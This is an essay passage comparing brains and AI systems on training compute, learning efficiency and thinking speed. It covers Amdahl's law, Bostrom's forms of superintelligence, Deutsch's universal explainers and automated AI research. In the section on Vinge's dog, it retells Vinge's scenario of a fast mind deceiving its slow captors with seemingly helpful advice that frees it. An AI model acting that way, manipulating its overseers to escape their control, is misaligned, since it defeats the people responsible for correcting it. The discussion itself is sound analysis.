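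A large part of the measured progress may come from two inventions whose benefits grew as developers trained larger models. A developer with a small budget would have gained much less from them. Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain at only about 20-fold for a run of 10^16 FLOP.

A serious weakness of this evidence is that the models had at most 29 million parameters, so estimating behaviour at 2023 levels of compute means extending the trend over about five orders of magnitude. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had also looked for gains that grow with scale and judged them negligible. But it relied on published results, in which newer methods usually came with more compute, so the two effects are hard to separate. Even a small controlled experiment is better evidence on this point.

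*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses an extreme case to show how such a limit could work:

ability = min(A, T) × T

One formula for ability uses A, the quality of the method, and T, the training compute. When T is 5, raising A from 10 to 100 leaves ability at 25. When T is 50, the same improvement raises ability from 500 to 2,500. The appendix that gives this formula also includes another interpretation of Gundlach and colleagues' results. Developers may have found methods that work well at large scale because they were preparing for large scale. If compute had stopped growing, they might have found different methods.

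Better data may matter more than either explanation allows. Patel and Han, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), combined model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public collections of text from the same years. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the oldest text to the newest made training 12 times as efficient, while switching from the oldest design to the newest made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their oldest design was already a transformer, so the comparison leaves out the biggest design change, the move to transformers. They also warn against concluding that work on design mattered little, because much of it keeps very large training runs from breaking down, and small experiments can't measure that benefit.

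Finding a better method also takes compute. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most of the clever ideas would not have appeared without cheaper hardware, because researchers find them by trial and error and would have run fewer trials. This can't be tested directly, but Stockfish's history and OpenAI's spending on experiments are both consistent with the claim. A machine's capacity can therefore leave out the compute that was used to find its method.

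### A childhood and a training run

People and language models also differ greatly in how much compute they use to learn. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the rate that Carlsmith thought was probably enough to match a brain, 20 years of life come to

10^15 FLOP/s × 6.3 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 6 × 10^23 FLOP

Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, has one of the largest published estimates of training compute, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about 800 times the computation a brain would do in 20 years at 10^15 FLOP/s. The ratio is very uncertain, because Carlsmith's main range for the brain is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The ratio would be about 80,000 at the low end of that range and about 8 at the high end.

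The gap in text is even larger. Someone who hears or reads 2,000 words an hour for 16 hours a day takes in about 210 million words by age 18. Recent large models have trained on tens of trillions of tokens, roughly 100,000 times as many.

People also learn by seeing, but that doesn't seem to explain why they need so little text. At up to 10^8 bits per second, one optic nerve could deliver about 4 × 10^16 bits over 20 years of waking life, far more than the text in a training run. But much of that is repetitive, and people who are born blind learn to reason without any of it.

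Evolution may have done some of the learning in advance. On this view, a newborn's brain is the product of millions of earlier lifetimes, and counting only the computation done in one lifetime is like counting only the last few days of a model's training. Byrnes mostly rejects this view. He accepts that the brain's design includes some finely adjusted details, but thinks a small team of programmers could work them out by trial and error.

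The size of the genome partly supports him. The genome has about 3 billion letters, each with four possible values, so it can hold at most 6 billion bits, or less than a gigabyte. The brain has at least 10^14 synapses, so genes can't set the strength of each one. They could still specify a very good way of learning, which might be worth many orders of magnitude of compute. Evolution is a less convincing explanation for why adults can learn new skills from so few examples. A trained model has absorbed far more text than any person, yet it still seems to need many more examples than an educated adult to learn a new skill.

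A child may also learn from better material than a model does. Parents and teachers choose what to explain next, and a child can ask a question or drop a cup to see what happens. Most of a model's training text was written for other purposes. Patel and Han's factor of 12 came only from choosing and cleaning web pages better, which suggests that better training material can make a large difference.

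Language models learn much more than any one person does. They can write in dozens of languages and answer questions about law, medicine and thousands of television programmes. If Byrnes is right that GPT-3 had about 100 times as much of this knowledge as a person, much of the extra compute went into learning a wider range of things, and a model that needed to know only what one mathematician knows might take far less compute to train. Developers also use some of the compute to train small models for longer, so that the models need less compute to run.

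Finally, the brain may have a better learning rule, the procedure that turns experience into changes in synapses. Reinforcement learning is the clearest example of a wasteful rule. A model may write tens of thousands of tokens attempting a problem and then receive only a signal of success or failure, which carries at most one bit of information. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that training on the longest chains of reasoning yields less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. By contrast, a student whose proof fails can often find the faulty line and learn from it.

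But xAI indicated that only about half of Grok 4's training compute went to reinforcement learning. The other half alone is 400 times the human total, and it went mainly to predicting text, which gives the model feedback on every token. A better learning rule would have to improve on text prediction too. Byrnes describes a related puzzle, for which he has no great explanation: the ratio of total compute used for learning to compute per second used for running is about seven orders of magnitude lower for brains than for a human-level machine extrapolated from language models.

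More than one of these explanations may be true, and nobody has measured how much each contributes, but they have different implications for the full-capacity argument. If the gap comes from breadth, machines may already learn about as efficiently as people and just learn more. If it comes from the learning rule, a machine with a brain's capacity and today's methods would learn much less than a person from the same experience, and not having to run a body would make up very little of the difference.

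### Simulations as large as a brain

Several groups have run simulations with as many model neurons as a human brain, and none has shown general intelligence.

In 2005 Izhikevich simulated a network of about 100 billion neurons and a quadrillion (10^15) synapses on 27 processors. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days. He wanted to show that a simulation of this size was possible and to study the rhythms that appeared in it. In 2012 researchers at IBM simulated about 530 billion very simple neurons and 137 trillion synapses on Sequoia, then one of the world's fastest supercomputers. The simulation ran about 1,500 times slower than real time. IBM was testing the design of a brain-inspired chip and did not claim to have modelled a human brain realistically.

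A group led by Fudan University in Shanghai later simulated 86 billion neurons and about 48 trillion synapses on some 14,000 graphics chips. Simulating one second of brain activity took one to two minutes. The researchers used brain scans to set the connections between regions, and adjusted the model until its activity resembled that of a person who was resting or looking at pictures. In 2025 neuroscientists at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany were preparing to simulate about 20 billion neurons, roughly the number in the human cortex, on the supercomputer Jupiter. They wanted to test theories of the brain that can't be tested properly with smaller models.

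These simulations rule out the idea that enough neurons and arithmetic produce intelligence by themselves. They are weaker evidence about whether a brain-sized network could be intelligent, because none had a fair chance to learn. Their synapse strengths mostly came from general statistics or from fitting brain scans, not from experience of the world. They also ran far too slowly to simulate a childhood's worth of learning. At Izhikevich's speed, one simulated year would take more than four million years, and even at the Fudan simulation's speed it would take at least 60 years.

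## What speed adds to intelligence

Neurons are slow compared with electronic circuits. In the passage that AI Impacts reproduces, Bostrom gives the top speed of a neuron as about 200 spikes a second and the speed of a modern processor as about 2 billion clock ticks a second. The ratio is ten million, but this alone does not show that a mind on a computer could think ten million times as fast as a person.

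But a spike involves more work than a clock tick. A neuron in the cortex combines signals from about 7,000 synapses, while a simple processor does roughly one addition per tick. Adding 7,000 inputs one by one would take the processor 3.5 microseconds, while a neuron firing 200 times a second takes 5 milliseconds per spike. By that count the processor is about 1,400 times as fast as one neuron, but the brain has nearly a hundred billion neurons working at once. Most synapses are silent at any given moment, so a program that skipped them would run faster, though still not ten million times as fast as a neuron.

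Language models allow a more realistic comparison. When the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example serves one user, it writes at most 48 tokens a second. A model of that size typically has about 80 layers, which run one after another for each token, so it runs at most about 3,800 layers a second, or one every 0.26 milliseconds. A neuron takes 5 milliseconds, so the model is only about 20 times as fast. Each layer involves several sequential steps, though, so the true ratio may be nearer 100.

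Signals also travel faster in machines. Nerve fibres carry them at 120 metres a second at most, while machines can send them as light, at 300 million metres a second. Bostrom points out that signal speed limits how large a brain can be and still work as a single unit. If a signal has to get from any part to any other and back within 10 milliseconds, a brain can be no more than about 60 centimetres across, while a machine could be the size of a dwarf planet.

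### A hundred steps in under a second

Slow neurons limit what a brain can do quickly. A neuron needs a few milliseconds to respond, and people solve difficult problems of vision and language in a few hundred milliseconds, so the brain must solve them in about 100 sequential steps. *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* calls this the hundred-step rule. The best AI programs when the paper was written needed millions of steps for the same problems and were less flexible. Bostrom thinks the brain may take only a few dozen sequential steps in under a second.

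The rule limits the number of steps in a row, not the total amount of work, because billions of neurons can take part in each step. This suits a task like recognising a face, in which the brain can examine many parts of the picture at once, but not one in which each step needs the result of the last. An example of the second kind is a procedure that halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and then repeats with the result. Starting from 27, the procedure takes 111 steps to reach 1, and nobody knows a general shortcut. A processor can finish in less than a microsecond, while a person needs several minutes with pencil and paper.

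The limit matters less over longer periods. An hour leaves time for hundreds of thousands of steps, although people make conscious choices far more slowly, at about ten bits per second.

Language models have a similar limit. A model with 80 layers can take only a few hundred steps in a row before it has to produce a token. It can take more by writing out its reasoning, because each token it writes becomes part of the input for another pass through the layers.

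### Reading, writing and finishing a task

How much faster a machine is than a person depends on the task. The table assumes the same 70-billion-parameter model running on one H100 chip at the chip's theoretical limits, and counts a token as three-quarters of a word. The human reading speed comes from Brysbaert's 2019 review of 190 studies, which found an average of 238 words a minute for English non-fiction.

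| Activity | Person | Model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 4 words a second | about 5,000 words a second | about 1,300 |
| Writing | 2 words a second (advanced typist) | 36 words a second | 18 |

At these speeds, a person takes seven hours to read a 100,000-word novel and the model takes about 20 seconds. The model's advantage in writing is much smaller because it can read many words at once but has to write them one after another. Better hardware and software can increase that advantage. In May 2025 NVIDIA reported that eight of its newer chips ran Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model, at more than 1,000 tokens a second for one user. That is about 375 times as fast as the typist.

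Writing speed can overstate how quickly a model thinks, because models often write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. If a problem takes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, a model writing 48 tokens a second needs about seven minutes to answer, so a person who sees the answer immediately would be much faster.

A fairer comparison would time whole tasks. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) tested models on work from 44 occupations and estimated that they finished about 100 times as fast as experienced professionals. This estimate counts only the models' running time, not the time people spend checking the results and correcting mistakes, which can be most of the total.

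### Amdahl's law and work that has to wait

Amdahl's law limits how much extra processors can speed up a job. If 95 per cent of a 20-hour job can run in parallel, the remaining hour still takes an hour, so the job can never run more than 20 times as fast.

| Processors | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 10.3 |
| 100 | 16.8 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 |
| Unlimited | 20 |

The first 20 processors make the job ten times as fast, and all the others together can't quite double that.

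The law affects the full-capacity argument because having no body to run would give a machine more parallel capacity, not faster steps. With twice the capacity for thought, it would do this job 1.9 times as fast. If only half the job could run in parallel, it would be 1.3 times as fast. Faster circuits, by contrast, shorten every step, so doubling their speed halves the time for either job. Sotala calculates that even a mind 10 per cent faster than another gains more than an extra month of thinking each year.

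Faster thinking has its own version of Amdahl's law, because much work involves waiting for something other than thought. If thinking takes up a share s of a project's time, and a machine thinks k times as fast as a person, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Suppose a biologist spends 60 per cent of her time thinking, reading and writing, and the rest waiting for cells to grow. A machine that thought a thousand times as fast would finish her projects 2.5 times as fast, and thinking a million times as fast would hardly improve on that. For a mathematician who spends only 1 per cent of his time waiting, the machine that thought a thousand times as fast would finish projects 91 times as fast.

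Waiting for people has the same effect. If a report takes an expert seven hours and a model four minutes, but the expert then spends an hour checking it, the report is finished 6.6 times as fast, not 105 times. If half the model's reports are so poor that the expert has to start again, the average speedup falls to about 1.5 times.

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) applies similar reasoning to research fields from cancer treatment to software design. In its model, AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. Their strength matters because the formula above assumes the waiting time is fixed. A fast mind might shorten it by planning experiments better, running several at once or replacing some with simulations, but it can do little to shorten a drug trial that has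 to follow patients for five years.

The same limit applies to what Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls a speed explosion, in which machines design faster computers, run on them and so design the next ones sooner. If each doubling of speed takes two years of the machines' own time, the doublings take 2, 1, ½, ¼ years and so on, and the speed becomes infinite within four years. Chalmers notes that the laws of physics rule out infinite speed. Manufacturing would slow the process long before that. If each doubling includes half a year of making chips, which faster thinking doesn't shorten, the first ten doublings take about eight years instead of four, and each later doubling takes at least another half-year.

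### Vinge's dog

A trained language model gives the same answers in half the time on a chip twice as fast. Whether this makes it more intelligent depends partly on the definition of intelligence. Chalmers assumes that speed and intelligence are independent. Legg and Hutter's formula also leaves out time, but the test by Hendrycks and colleagues includes speed as one of ten abilities.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the science-fiction writer and mathematician Vinge (1993) distinguished speed from intelligence but took speed seriously. He imagined a person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would last about 32 seconds for the captors. Vinge had little doubt that, over the years, the prisoner could come up with seemingly helpful advice that would incidentally set them free. He called a very fast but otherwise human-like mind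 "weak superhumanity".

By "strong superhumanity", Vinge meant more than a human mind running fast. He admitted that it was hard to say exactly what it would be like. To illustrate the difference, he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At a million times normal speed, a thousand years would pass in about nine hours. He expected the dog to still think like a dog unless someone had cleverly rewired its mind first.

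Vinge's example of a sped-up dog mind is persuasive, but a thousand years without insight wouldn't prove much by itself. People with brains much like ours lived for tens of thousands of years without writing or algebra, though they could have learned both if someone had invented them. Dogs don't learn algebra even when people try to teach them, which is a better reason to doubt that speed would give a dog human insight.

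Experiments with language models partly support Vinge. McFadyen and colleagues found that extra tokens hardly helped any model answer medical questions, but that on very difficult mathematics they helped most of the newer models more than the oldest. The gain from more time therefore depends on both the mind and the problem.

### Three ways to exceed a human mind

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which *Superintelligence 5*, an online guide for a reading group, summarises:

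- A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. It does best at jobs that divide into parts.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do work that other animals can't. It need not be faster than a person.

Each form is best suited to different tasks, but Bostrom thinks any of them could eventually create the others. A fast mind, for example, could use its extra time to design a better one.

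The reading-group guide argues that working faster is usually more useful than adding people. A person who worked ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one. A group also has to divide up the work and spend time communicating. Groups benefit from having members who know different things and approach problems differently, but the guide argues that one fast mind could try different approaches in turn.

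A commenter on the guide claims that having more scientists has added almost nothing to science. From four lists of important advances, he calculates that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He estimates that the number of scientists grew by about the same factor, so the total number of advances hardly changed. He blames the scientific community's limited ability to notice and use what its members discover.

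Others replied that the easy discoveries came first. One, who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said that the first important experiment was fairly simple, but within a few years publishable work required stacking several sheets with almost perfect precision. He also doubted that science would keep up its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s. Both explanations fit the count, so it is weak evidence that more minds don't help. If discoveries do get harder, a faster mind would face the same problem.

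### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, denies that any mind could be superior to ours in kind. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, reproduces his main argument from *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). A universal computer can run any program if it has enough time and memory. In his view, brains are universal in this sense, so only speed and memory can limit what their hardware can do. People can overcome both limits with tools, as they have long done with pencil and paper.

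Deutsch rejects the idea that some truths would be beyond human understanding however much help people had. He argues that this amounts to saying that part of the world has no explanation, which he compares to believing in the supernatural. He calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can understand anything that anyone can. He guesses that a true artificial intelligence would be a universal explainer too. It could differ from a person in speed, memory and what it had learned, but not in what it could come to understand.

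A person can carry out a program without understanding what it does. Writing one token with a 70-billion-parameter model takes 1.4 × 10^11 operations. Someone doing one operation a second by hand would need over 4,000 years per token, and could finish without knowing what language the answer was in. A commenter in the online discussion says that he could have taught himself the rules of symbolic logic in kindergarten, but would have had no idea what they were for. Deutsch distinguishes running programs from explaining things, so his claim that people can explain everything needs support beyond the fact that their brains can compute everything.

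Deutsch can agree with Vinge about the dog, because he doesn't think dogs are universal explainers. In *David Deutsch*, the interview Patel published, he attributes the clever behaviour of animals to elaborate inherited programs that involve no creativity. In his view, speeding up such a program would never turn it into a person.

Deutsch thinks there is only one important threshold in intelligence, and that people have already crossed it. Vinge and Bostrom think there could be minds as far above ours as ours are above a dog's. But Bostrom's claim requires only that some work is beyond people in practice, whereas Deutsch's is about what people could understand with any amount of time, memory and help. If an explanation would take a person a million years to learn, both could be right.

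If machines had a working theory that they could explain to one another, but that people couldn't grasp however long they studied it and whatever tools they used, that would be strong evidence against Deutsch. But nobody could be sure that another century of study wouldn't be enough. Evidence against Vinge and Bostrom is easier to imagine collecting. Researchers could slow advanced machines to human speed and give them no more memory than people have. If the machines then did no better than well-taught people at anything, their advantage would seem to come from speed and memory rather than from a superior quality of thought.

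To test Deutsch's claim, Patel cited a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults had such poor literacy that they couldn't do tasks like adding up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether those adults could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch answered that severe brain damage can limit a person, but that so many people can't have faulty hardware. He attributed the differences between people to what they had learned and wanted to learn, just as an English speaker might never be motivated enough to do the work of learning Mandarin.

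Patel replied that identical twins raised apart have very similar IQs, and that brain size correlates with IQ. Deutsch suggested that parents might unknowingly respond to some trait that twins share, and treat both children in ways that affect their IQ. This is possible, but he could not name such a trait. His suggestion also doesn't easily explain why the sibling with the larger brain tends to score higher. A difference in IQ could still be a difference in how quickly people learn, which Deutsch's theory allows.

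Deutsch doesn't accept that getting better at imitating people brings a machine closer to thinking, so language models don't settle the matter. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that he agreed a future model would be convincing evidence of general intelligence if it solved quantum gravity, a major unsolved problem in physics, and explained why it chose the problem and how it found the solution. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had suggested this example.

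### Speed, numbers and quality of workers

A thought experiment about AI research puts speed, numbers and quality side by side. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, imagine three companies that have the same total compute for their experiments:

| Company | Working time | Staff | Quality of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 1 week | 800 | Nobody better than the typical researcher today |
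| NormalCorp | 1 year | 4,000 | Today's mixture |
| AutomatedCorp | 50 years | 200,000 | All as good as the best today |

AutomatedCorp represents a company that has replaced its researchers with AI systems. Its work would also take one calendar year, but its researchers would work 50 times as fast as people. Working day and night accounts for a factor of three, so the systems would think at most 17 times as fast as a person at work.

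Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve very little. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would match its progress in a tenth of the time or less. AutomatedCorp's advantage over NormalCorp is at least as large as NormalCorp's over SlowCorp, so he argues that AutomatedCorp should progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. His best guess is 20 times as fast.

The guess of 20 is small compared with the extra labour. Fifty times the staff, each with 50 times the working time, make 2,500 times as many hours of work. Greenblatt and Lifland discount extra staff heavily, treating an increase from 4,000 people to 200,000 as worth about the same as one from 800 to 4,000, roughly a factor of three. They do not discount speed, so the two together amount to about 160 times the useful labour, before counting quality. A guess of only 20 therefore implies a serious bottleneck elsewhere, most obviously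 in the fixed supply of compute for experiments.

The argument assumes that an increase would matter about as much as a decrease. Greenblatt and Lifland illustrate the main objection with a wheat farm. With a hundredth of its usual water, the farm produces much less, but with a hundred times its usual water it produces hardly any more, because it runs short of land. Similarly, an AI company may already have about the right balance of researchers and compute. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that the balance is so delicate, because the compute available to AI research has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since AlexNet, and more compute has kept helping.

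A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025) replies that the bottleneck could be the number of experiments run near the largest scale of the day, which has not grown in the same way. If so, past growth in compute doesn't show that AutomatedCorp could avoid the bottleneck. Greenblatt and Lifland say that experiments could settle how much extra labour helps, but nobody has run them at this scale, so the figure of 20 remains a guess.

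The effect of researcher quality is also hard to separate from the other factors. SlowCorp loses its best researchers, while AutomatedCorp gains many who are as good as its existing best. If a few exceptional people produce most of the important ideas, losing them could hurt a company more than adding thousands like them would help.

### Quick reactions and test scores

Psychologists have compared mental speed with intelligence in people for over a century. In a typical test, one of four lights comes on and the participant presses the button beneath it as quickly as possible. Almost anyone can do this correctly, so the only important difference between participants is how long they take.

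People who respond faster tend to get higher scores on intelligence tests. Sheppard and Vernon (2008) reviewed 172 studies with more than 50,000 participants and found an average correlation of 0.24 between speed and test scores. That is the same size as the correlation between IQ and brain volume.

The correlation between speed and intelligence can be larger when participants are more varied than the students tested in many studies. Deary, Der and Ford (2001) tested 900 Scots aged about 56. The correlation was 0.31 when participants only had to react to a signal, and 0.49 when they had to choose among four buttons. A correlation this strong is surprising because the choice takes a fraction of a second and requires no knowledge.

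One explanation is that speed causes intelligence. People can keep only a few things in mind, and these fade within seconds, so someone who works faster can combine more of them before they disappear. On this view, faster neurons would let a person solve problems that were previously too complicated, as well as solve the same problems sooner.

Another explanation is that speed and intelligence have a common cause, such as good health or well-insulated nerve fibres. Attention may also contribute. A person's slowest responses usually predict their test score better than their fastest do, which suggests that people with lower scores lose concentration more often. Many intelligence tests also have time limits, which reward speed directly.

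Reaction time is also an imperfect measure of mental speed. Von Krause, Radev and Voss (2022) analysed data from more than a million people, whose reactions started to slow in their twenties. They used a statistical model to separate how quickly people weighed the evidence from how cautious they were and how long they needed to press the key. Most of the early slowing came from greater caution and slower movement, and mental speed remained high until about 60.

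Brain-wave recordings suggest that intelligence is linked to speed in particular stages of thinking. Schubert, Hagemann and Frischkorn (2017) tested 122 people and found that more intelligent people were faster in the later stages, which involve attention and memory, but not throughout the brain. They estimated that speed in these stages accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in general intelligence. The sample was small for such a strong claim, and faster waves could as easily be a result of a better-organised brain as a cause of higher intelligence.

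An experiment that changes people's speed is better evidence about cause than a correlation. In *Faster, but not smarter*, Schubert and colleagues later gave people nicotine, which speeds up some mental processes, and compared it with a placebo. The nicotine made some of their responses faster but did not raise their scores on a reasoning test. The change in speed was small and brief, so a larger or lifelong difference might still matter.
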